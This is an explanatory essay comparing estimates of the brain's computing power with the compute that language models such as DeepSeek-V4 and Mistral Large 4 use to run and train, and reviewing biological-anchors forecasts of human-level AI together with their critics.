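| Yudkowsky, 286 | A superintelligence | A few million operations per second |
| Yudkowsky, 1995 home computer | People, after a hundred to a thousand years | About 10^8 operations per second |
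| Byrnes, upper bound | People, three years after the method is widely known | 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Metaculus, median in 2025 | People, apparently five years after the first demonstration | 1.6×10^17 FLOP/s |

These arguments are about how little computation a human-level system could need, and the first one may use much more. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about the 286 and still expect the first system to fill a data center, because its developers will use whatever program they find first. Colossus 2 has a rated speed about 20 million times Byrnes's upper bound, so that program could be very inefficient and still run on it.

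Byrnes thinks the first human-level system could still be small. Researchers do far more experiments on small computers than on the largest ones, so a startup or a university group might discover a much better algorithm and reach human level with the hardware it already has. The first doubt he lists is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. The early systems, and perhaps those of the next few years, would then need far more computing power than a gaming PC has.

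The computation needed to create the system is even less certain. Byrnes points out that the brain of a 20-year-old engineer has done about 20 times as much computation in its lifetime as it does in one year of work. For AI, the analyst Holden Karnofsky has suggested that training takes several hundred million times as much computation as a year of work. A system that runs on 10^14 FLOP/s would need about 6×10^22 FLOP of training at a ratio of 20 and about 10^30 at a ratio of 300 million. At its full rated speed, Colossus 2 would finish the first training run in half a minute and the second in about 14 years. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

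## What AI systems in use show about the computation needed

The computation an AI system uses is enough for the job it does. The more of human ability that job covers, the more this shows about how much computation human-level AI would need.

Chess covers very little of what the brain does, but it shows how badly people can misjudge what a task requires. In a 2018 comparison of chess programs with insect brains, Christiano wrote that people had once expected games like chess and Go to be hard for machines. Players feel they are using all their intelligence, but a fairly simple program can beat them.

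In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes checked the comparison using online guesses about the size of a related Go program, either 23 million or 46 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, supports the lower guess. Its 38 main layers have 256 × 256 × 9 parameters each, or about 22 million in total, compared with a honeybee's billion synapses.

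The amount of arithmetic is less favorable to Christiano's claim. A network of this size needs about 3×10^9 FLOP to evaluate a position, and AlphaZero evaluated about 60,000 positions per second in its matches, for a total of nearly 2×10^14 FLOP/s. That is more than a thousand times what Carlsmith's method gives for a bee's brain, and well within his range for a human brain.

But AlphaZero uses far more computation than good chess requires. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10, a performance rating higher than any human player's peak rating. It ran on a mobile phone with a 528-megahertz processor, which could do at most about 5×10^8 simple operations per second, near the bottom of the range for a bee. One tournament is a small sample, but it suggests that Christiano was right about computation as well as size, at least for a program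 people designed specifically for chess.

### Running a language model

Language models do a much wider range of work. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and write an answer one token at a time. For each token, a parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for predicting how models improve with scale, therefore puts the computation for running a model at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

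Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, contains 128 specialized subnetworks called experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, only four of them work at each step, along with one that is always active. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the totals as 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion. At a speed of 100 tokens per second, the arithmetic is:

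2 FLOP × 52 billion active parameters = about 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 FLOP per token × 100 tokens per second = about 10^13 FLOP/s

This is one hundredth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. It is at the bottom of his plausible range, and the top is 10,000 times higher. To use 10^15 FLOP/s at this speed, a model would need about 5 trillion active parameters, nearly 100 times as many as Mistral Large 4.

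A speed of 100 tokens per second is also much faster than people talk. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, gives a median conversation rate of about 200 words per minute and counts two tokens per word, which makes about 7 tokens per second. At that rate, Mistral Large 4 would need only about 7×10^11 FLOP/s.

*More than MACs* uses the same rate to compare energy use. Dividing the brain's power by the number of words a person speaks per second gives a median of 6 joules per word. Published measurements for language models on Nvidia's H100 and B100 chips, converted at two tokens per word, are lower. A model can use less energy per word than the brain, even if each operation takes more energy, because it does far fewer operations. A brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s is estimated to do about 20 times as many operations per joule as the Colossus 2 data center. But it would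 perform 3×10^14 FLOP in the time it takes to say one word, over a thousand times more than the roughly 2×10^11 FLOP Mistral Large 4 needs to write one.

The comparison attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech, even though a speaker's brain is also handling vision, posture and vital functions. *More than MACs* defends this on the grounds that a brain can't switch those activities off. A more serious problem is that some words can take much more thought than others. A person may spend an hour deciding on one sentence, and a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives a one-word answer.

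### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 2 FLOP per parameter does not include attention, the process by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text doubles the comparisons for each new token and roughly quadruples the total. For long texts, attention can take more computation than the rest of the model.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs about 10^11 FLOP per token before attention is counted. When it works with a million tokens of text, its total computation per token is 27 percent of what the company's earlier model V3.2 needs. V3.2 must therefore use at least 3.6×10^11 FLOP per token at that length, about five times what its 37 billion active parameters account for. V4-Pro avoids most of this extra computation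 by compressing its record of earlier text. Attention can thus raise the estimate severalfold, but the increase depends heavily on the model's design.

For a single user, reading from memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, a computer running Mistral Large 4 at 100 tokens per second has to read 52 gigabytes of active parameters 100 times a second, or 5.2 terabytes per second. An H100 would be too slow because it can read only about 3.4 terabytes per second, although the arithmetic would take only half a percent of its rated 8-bit speed. The computer also has to store all 1.05 trillion parameters, since the next token may need different experts. News.at reports that every example on the model's information page uses eight graphics chips.

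Measurements in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) show how much capacity this can waste. The engineers ran V4-Flash, the smaller DeepSeek model, which has about 13 billion active parameters, on four AMD accelerators with a combined rated speed of about 1.4×10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The table converts their results into FLOP by counting 2 FLOP per active parameter and leaving out attention.

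| Work | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one answer | 89 | 2.3×10^12 | 0.2 percent |
| Writing 64 answers at once | 1,327 | 3.5×10^13 | 2.4 percent |
| Reading 16 long texts at once | 10,263 | 2.7×10^14 | 18 percent |

The machine reuses the parameters it has fetched when it processes many tokens together, but when it writes only one answer, it spends most of its time waiting for data. If a larger model used its hardware this poorly, it would need a machine rated at about 6×10^15 FLOP/s to do 10^13 FLOP/s of useful arithmetic. That rating is higher than Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Comparing a model's arithmetic with a brain estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much hardware one user needs.

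Long reasoning increases the total computation but not the rate. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second performs about 5×10^15 FLOP in more than eight minutes. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do as much in five seconds. Running many copies raises the rate. A thousand copies working on parts of the same problem would use 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain figure.

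The calculation also excludes learning, which Carlsmith's brain estimate includes. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. *ScAn-Bench* uses a figure of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. A model that learned from every token in this way would need about 3×10^13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second.

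### How much of a person's work the models can do

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, which uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests when set to its maximum reasoning effort. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek estimated it was three to six months behind the best closed models at the time. In DeepSeek's own tests of multi-step tasks using software tools, it did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5.

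V4-Flash needs about a quarter as much computation per token as V4-Pro. It got comparable results on reasoning tasks when it could generate more tokens before answering, but it had less factual knowledge and did worse on the most complex tasks with tools. Extra time can apparently make up for a smaller network when the answer can be worked out, but not when it depends on a fact the model never stored. Low computation per token may therefore require plenty of memory, as in the argument over how much a gaming PC would need to store.

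Mistral Large 4, released in the autumn of 2026, can take in up to a million tokens at once and supposedly handles more than 160 languages, far more than any person speaks. Mistral says the model scores higher on Artificial Analysis's combined index of tests than any other Western model whose parameters are open to download, though Chinese open models score higher. The company also reports that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, the highest rate measured for an open model. news.at points out that all these results come from Mistral itself.

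Most of these results compare models with other models. They show that a few percent of a brain's estimated computing power, or less, is enough for a wide range of written work, but they don't show that it is enough for a whole job. A new employee remembers last month's project and gets better at the next one, while a model with fixed parameters can use last month's work only if someone, or the model itself, puts a record of it into the text it is processing. Tests with short, clear questions hardly measure this ability to learn from earlier work.

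OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for those models. If one of them had ten times as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4, it would need 10^14 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second, still a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. But the companies might have many copies of a model work on one answer, which would raise the total by an unknown factor. V4-Pro gives some indirect evidence, because it did better than GPT-5.2 on the reasoning tests with about 10^11 FLOP per token. That much computation is therefore enough for that level of performance, even if GPT-5.2 uses more.

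Researchers who need to estimate the computation for human-level AI still tend to start with the brain. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, assumes that the share of human tasks AI can do depends on the compute used both to train it and to run it. For the hardest tasks, it takes Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and raises it by one or two orders of magnitude. The result is 1,000 to 10,000 times what Mistral Large 4 uses at 100 tokens per second. *GATE* therefore allows that the tasks today's models can't do may need far more computation than the ones they can.

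Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate how many AI systems might soon exist with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, which could lead people to give them moral consideration. One of his methods divides the projected total capacity of AI chips by what one such system might need. The result depends heavily on the figure chosen for each system. At its full rated speed, Colossus 2 could run about 2 million systems at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 200 million at 10^13. Shiller also notes that one model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, so it isn't obvious what to count.

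### More than a lifetime of computation to train

Training gives the opposite result. With a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, lifetime compute, the brain's total while a person grows up, is 10^24 FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* states that the company trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the same kind of arithmetic gives its training compute:

6 FLOP × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens = about 10^25 FLOP

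Running V4-Pro at 100 tokens per second therefore takes about a hundredth of a brain's computing power, and training it took about as much computation as a brain does in ten lifetimes. The training estimate covers only the main stage, not the later stages that taught the model to follow instructions and solve problems, or any experiments DeepSeek did beforehand.

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token is fairly accurate. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model from Swiss universities with 70 billion parameters. Its developers added up the individual training operations, including attention, and got 6.74×10^24 FLOP. The rule gives 6.3×10^24 for the roughly 15 trillion training tokens, about 7 percent less.

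Training much smaller models also takes more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to a series of open models. For models with experts, it counts only the active parameters. The table combines some of its figures with those for Apertus and the DeepSeek models. The last column assumes 10^24 FLOP per lifetime.

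| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second | Training compute in FLOP | Lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8×10^11 | 8.6×10^23 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1.6×10^12 | 1.7×10^24 | 1.7 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 2.6×10^12 | 1.3×10^24 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 2.6×10^12 | 2.5×10^24 | 2.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 1.4×10^13 | 6.7×10^24 | 6.7 |
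| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.8×10^12 | 9.7×10^24 | 9.7 |

Only outside estimates are available for closed models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP, and that training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5×10^26. *GATE* gives a rounder figure of 10^25 for GPT-4. On Epoch's figures, training GPT-4 took about 20 lifetimes of brain computation, and training Grok 4 took about 500.

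The contrast between running and training depends on the brain estimate. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime of brain computation comes to 10^26 FLOP. Every model in the table took less than a tenth of that to train, though Grok 4 would have taken about five lifetimes. At 10^13 FLOP/s, V4-Pro running at 100 tokens per second uses about as much computing power as a brain, and its training took nearly 1,000 lifetimes. The contrast is clear for the larger open models only in the middle of Carlsmith's range, where they need less computing power than a brain to run and more than a lifetime of brain computation to train.

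### Why the ratio is so different for people

The ratio of training compute to a year's running compute, which puzzled Byrnes, was about 20 for an engineer and several hundred million in Karnofsky's estimate for AI. For a current language model, the number of active parameters cancels out, because it affects training and running equally:

ratio = (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (2 × parameters × tokens per year) = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens per year

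At 100 tokens per second, a model processes about 3.2 billion tokens in a year, so the ratio for V4-Pro is about 31,000. At the speed of human conversation, the ratio would be about 470,000. Both figures are far above 20 and far below Karnofsky's. For the ratio to reach 300 million at 100 tokens per second, a model would need almost 10,000 times as much training text as V4-Pro had.

Most of the gap between V4-Pro and the engineer comes from the amount of text V4-Pro was trained on. Someone who heard or read 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about 1.4 billion words in 20 years, or 2.8 billion tokens. V4-Pro's training text was more than 10,000 times as long. The person also learned from seeing, moving and handling things, which the word count doesn't include.

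Developers also choose a high ratio of training computation to running computation. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training computation produces the best language model when the model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 4,500 per parameter. A company that expects to run a model often can save computation overall by training a smaller model for longer. The high ratio is therefore partly a business decision, and a developer with different priorities could use less computation for training and more for running.

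*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives an explanation that applies DeepMind's finding to people, which it attributes to Carl Shulman, who writes about the effects of advanced AI. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, 20 tokens per parameter comes to 2×10^15 tokens. Hearing that many at the speed of conversation would take more than nine million years. Evolution couldn't give people that much training because they would die of other causes first. On this view, the brain is a much larger network than a language model but learns from far less data.

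Byrnes thinks this is part of the explanation but doubts that it is most of it. He believes the brain's memory is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. But at one byte per parameter, even his later limit of 100 gigabytes would require more than 9,000 years of conversation, so a smaller memory alone doesn't bring the figure close to a human lifetime. He also points out that people's skills tend to level off, which is hard to explain if they could keep improving for millions of years, although aging complicates the evidence. Finally, he thinks the cortex learns so differently from a language model that DeepMind's rule probably doesn't apply to it.

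A ratio of 20 would make training much more widely available. Twenty computers that could each run a human-level system could together train one in a year, if the work divided evenly among them. With a ratio of several hundred million, only a few organizations could train such a system. Byrnes doubts that the difference matters much for controlling AI, because he expects the parameters of a trained system to leak sooner or later. Anyone who had them could adapt the system with far less computation than its training took.

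### One lifetime or all of evolution

Comparing training compute with a human lifetime assumes that a person's education corresponds to a model's training. Some people object that evolution trained the brain. A newborn's brain has distinct regions, particular types of cells and inborn drives, while a language model usually starts with random parameters. If evolution counts as training, the brain's total includes the computation done by the nervous systems of a vast number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Every model in the table would then have taken far less computation to create than a human brain.

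Byrnes thinks a lifetime is the better comparison. He likens the genome to the code an AI developer writes to specify a network's structure and how it learns, and a person's experience to the training run. Children learn to speak Mandarin or English within a few years, though neither language is in their DNA. Reading and programming are also too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for them specifically.

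A single training run is more like a single human lifetime than like evolution. People who prefer the comparison with evolution can argue that good code is hard to find, and that evolution tested a great many brain designs to arrive at this one. But AI developers have also tested many designs, and the 10^25 FLOP for V4-Pro don't include the failed experiments and earlier models that led to it. Anyone who counts evolution's search should also count decades of AI research, so evolution is a closer match for the whole field's search for a design that works. Forecasters have used both lifetimes and evolution as biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that serve as guesses at the training compute human-level AI needs.

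Neither comparison includes the human work behind the text that language models learn from. People wrote most of that text, and much of it records what they found out through centuries of observation, experiment and argument. A model can learn from a physics textbook without repeating the work that went into it. Children also learn from books and teachers, but V4-Pro had thousands of times as much text as anyone could read. A system that had to make discoveries it couldn't learn from text might need far more computation than was used to train these models.

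## AI forecasts based on brain computation and their critics

Hans Moravec made one of the first detailed forecasts of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He then extended the trend in computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at the same time.

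Supercomputers passed 10^13 FLOP/s earlier than forecast. Japan's Earth Simulator scored 3.6×10^13 on the TOP500 test in 2002, and a year later Virginia Tech passed 10^13 with a cluster of Apple computers that cost about $5 million. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives the year as 2008, but that was when supercomputers passed 10^15. Human-level AI did not follow. By 1999 Moravec had already moved his date for it from 2010 to 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting group's account of its own method. He had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but if computing power doubles every 18 months, that explains only five of the thirty years.

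Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2×10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Supercomputers passed that figure in 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 reached 3.4×10^16 FLOP/s, but cheap computers have improved more slowly than he predicted. In 2023 the RTX 4090 gaming card sold for about $1,600 and performed 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, about 1/240 of his brain estimate. Low-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, the late 2020s, has not yet passed.

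Moravec's AI forecast failed even though computers reached the power he predicted. One explanation is that he counted the computation needed to run a mind but not the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky thinks it was a mistake to base the forecast on the brain at all.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when some developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Epoch AI says her approach treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The blogger Scott Alexander goes through her calculation in detail in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

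She started with Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. A comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts suggested that nature usually does better, so she assumed that AI would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP/s. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, a neural network using that much computation would have about 10^15 parameters, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Based on how training requirements had grown with network size, she estimated that training it would take at least 10^30 FLOP.

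The total also depends on what Cotra called the horizon, which is how long the system must act before it can tell how well it did. This could be a second for playing a slot machine, while founding a company may take ten years. A short horizon is enough if AI can learn a job from short pieces of it, as a writer might learn to write a book by practicing sentences. Cotra didn't know which horizon human-level work requires, so she used three, each needing a thousand times as much training compute as the one before.

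Three more anchors came directly from biology. One was lifetime compute. Another treated the genome as a very small network, with about 7.5×10^8 parameters, that has to be trained over a long horizon. The last was the computation done by all nervous systems during evolution:

10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals alive at a time × 10^5 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The figure per animal is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10^45 FLOP for this anchor, but both the multiplication and Cotra's own model give 10^41. The total covers only nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment, and Cotra was less sure how much computation that would add.

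The table lists the simple calculations beside the medians Cotra used for 2020. The halving times are her assumptions about how fast better algorithms would reduce each requirement.

| Anchor | Simple calculation, FLOP | Cotra's median for 2020, FLOP | Halving time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24 | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 10^31 | 3 years | 20% |
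| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 3×10^34 | 2 years | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 10^38 | 2 years | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 3×10^33 | 3 years | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 2 years | 10% |

The weights are her judgments of how plausible each anchor is. They add up to 90 percent, and she reserved the other 10 percent for the possibility that all six are too low. Her median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple figure. The simple figure was hard to believe without adjustment because GPT-3 had already taken nearly that much computation to train and was far below human level.

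Cotra then converted the computation into dollars. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and she expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1 percent of a large country's GDP.

A simplified version of the calculation for the medium horizon shows how these trends combine. Cotra allowed algorithms to reduce that requirement by a factor of about 1,000 at most, which they would do by 2040. By 2044, a dollar would buy almost 800 times as much computation as in 2020:

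3×10^34 FLOP ÷ 1,000 = 3×10^31 FLOP

3×10^31 FLOP ÷ 7.8×10^19 FLOP per dollar = about $390 billion

That is a little under 1 percent of what the American economy would produce in 2044 if it grew by 3 percent a year. The higher anchors take longer to become affordable. Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

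Alexander tried his own settings in her spreadsheet. He changed the weights, cut the maximum spending to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but this doesn't show that the model is robust, because his changes partly canceled out. Faster algorithms bring the date forward, while lower spending and slower declines in hardware prices push it back.

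### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argues that when AI will be built depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no graph of the second and almost no information about the third. He thinks an error in either of the last two ruins the forecast, however carefully forecasters estimate the brain's computation.

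He compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that a brain and a chip use energy in completely different ways. They know much less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first human-level AI will use it. He thinks this ignorance is the only reason it seems sensible to base a forecast on the brain's computation.

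He finds it obvious that a machine could in principle need less computation than a brain. A computer that does 1,000 operations in sequence can do the work of 1,000 simultaneous ones, but simultaneous operations often can't replace a sequence, because one step needs the result of another. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so whatever a person does at a glance takes perhaps 100 sequential steps, and the brain makes up for its slowness with huge numbers of parallel parts. This is a good reason to expect some savings, but it doesn't show how large they are or when anyone will find them.

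The history of AI gives Yudkowsky a better argument about dates. When Moravec wrote his book, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, without a long training phase. In 2007 the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to use much more computation to make a single model much better. Training neural networks with enormous amounts of computation became normal only later. Moravec couldn't have included that computation in his forecast, and Yudkowsky thinks Cotra was equally unable to include whatever method would come next.

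Cotra modeled algorithmic progress as a steady fall in the computation needed for one kind of training. Yudkowsky thinks developers will instead switch to methods that use computation differently. He applied her assumption to the past. If requirements halve every two to three years, 2006 methods with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power should have been able to play Go at a professional level. He didn't believe they could have, and neither did several of his readers.

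He also brought up Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always put human-level AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett, a reader, checked the rule against a collection of past forecasts and found that a fitted trend line didn't match the rule well. After he removed every forecast later than 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Alexander counts Kurzweil's forecast as 22 years ahead, but that uses 2023, Kurzweil's date for the hardware. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was closer to thirty years away.

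A suspicious pattern in old forecasts is a reason to examine Cotra's more closely, but it can't show which of her inputs is wrong.

### An upper limit instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, thought Yudkowsky had attacked a claim that Cotra didn't make. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he points out that she allowed for entirely different routes to transformative AI. By the time a developer can afford the expensive route, somebody will have used that route or a cheaper one, so her estimate is a soft upper limit, a level of computation that will probably be enough. But she treated it as a central estimate because she also saw reasons to expect delays, such as a shortage of training data.

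Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. His main audience was people who assumed transformative AI was nowhere near. Even a generous estimate of the computation needed could lead them to expect it sooner. He did not think the method should persuade anyone to give up an earlier date they held for other reasons.

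In response to the comparison with electricity, Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power level, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation meets conditions like these fairly well. This is a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, but judgments of how well AI systems match insects at equal computation are subjective. Cotra judged a program that plays the video game StarCraft to be about as impressive as a honeybee, and Alexander wondered at what tasks the two were comparable.

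Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about an upper limit. An estimate is an upper limit only if the method works at all, and he doubted that it did. He suspected that a network with GPT's exact design, enlarged to the size Cotra calculated and trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In his essay, an imaginary debate, Open Philanthropy replies that he can't also call the estimate too high, because if the method might fail, AI could take more computation than Cotra thought. Yudkowsky concedes that this is partly fair but distinguishes two claims. He thinks the anchors provide very little information about dates, and he expects AI sooner because of his own view of it, which doesn't depend on them.

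Karnofsky thought something not too far from GPT would probably work, given enough computation and decades of improvement. Progress since then supports his view of how far such systems could go, since the language models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3 and still learn mostly by the same general method. But they aren't an exact test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because their designs and training have changed and none is as large as the network Cotra imagined. One change is the use of specialized subnetworks called experts, as in DeepSeek-V4 and Mistral Large 4. Yudkowsky had given this technique as an example of a modest advance that could upset Cotra's calculation, though he said he didn't expect it to succeed.

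They also disagree about Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020. Karnofsky, whose own median estimate in 2021 was about 2060, considered it impressively good for something so unfamiliar, and much better than the common view that human-level AI was too remote to think about. By that generous standard, the method has done reasonably well, though someone who had made plans for 2010 would judge it less favorably.

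### The dependence on Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, someone will eventually be able to afford even enough to simulate evolution.

The cost under the medium-horizon anchor depends heavily on falling hardware prices. If prices didn't fall at all after 2020, the cost would be $300 trillion even with the full thousandfold gain from algorithms, roughly three times what the world produces in a year. But prices don't have to keep falling forever, since the cost would be $30 billion if chips became 10,000 times as cost-effective and then stopped improving.

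Cotra tried something similar in a conservative version of her forecast. Karnofsky's *Replies to Ancient Tweets* says it assumed that price-performance doubled only every three and a half years and stopped improving after a total gain of 10,000 times. The combined forecast still gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, so a slower Moore's law delays her median by decades.

Alexander never fully understood the objection, because every forecast assumes that some things will continue. He later gave nostalgebraist credit for warning readers, almost in passing, to trust Cotra's results less because, by her own account, she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

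### A forecast of less than 1 percent

Other critics thought Cotra's dates were too early. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had studied semiconductor physics.

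Their demanding target is for AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than about $25 an hour. They guess there is an 80 percent chance that such a system needs computation within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. They also estimate that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. These assumptions give a 16 percent chance that AI becomes cheap enough in time.

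That is one of ten steps, and they multiply the probabilities:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
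| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The high brain figure affects the result less than one might expect. If cheap computation were certain, the product would rise from 0.4 to only 2.5 percent, so a reader who prefers Carlsmith's figure could remain largely pessimistic. The production step also depends partly on how much computation is needed, but raising its probability to 100 percent as well would bring the product to only about 5 percent.

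Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low number. They say they allowed for this by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, and by describing the steps broadly enough to cover different routes. Some of the steps still seem avoidable. For instance, AI could change the world greatly without good robots, and a system that helped design robots and chips would make the later steps easier.

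Language models are evidence against their computing estimate, at least for office work. At 100 tokens per second, Mistral Large 4 needs about 10^13 FLOP/s, one ten-millionth of the low end of their estimate for the brain. Current models still don't do most jobs from start to finish, so this evidence doesn't refute the estimate for complete automation.

### Why 2052 began to look late

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model that extended hers by letting AI speed up AI research, and its median was 2043. In his 2026 review, Alexander writes that 2052 no longer seems plausible and looks for the input that caused the error. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, with growth rates measured by Epoch AI.

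The growth rates are for effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. If developers train with twice the computation and an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

| | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | About 2.8 times a year | 3.6 times a year |
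| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times a year | 3.0 times a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, even though a billion-dollar training run seemed strange in 2020. They left out the trend toward longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms, which accounts for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

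With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 for full automation of the economy. Crox used slightly different growth rates from the ones Alexander quotes, about 12 times a year against 2.5 in Davidson's original. His scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035, with 2027 or 2028 as the central one. He also added an estimate of how much AI research the systems of the time could already automate. The 2030 result therefore comes from a later model with an extra feedback loop and a more demanding goal, not from Cotra's model with one number corrected.

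Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had identified part of the problem a few years earlier. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and he criticized her model for using single values instead of ranges for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in prices. Using ranges would probably have raised the probability of early dates above the forecast's roughly 10 percent.

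### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The best one in 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on improving a clear image-test score but had no direct way yet to measure progress toward transformative AI.

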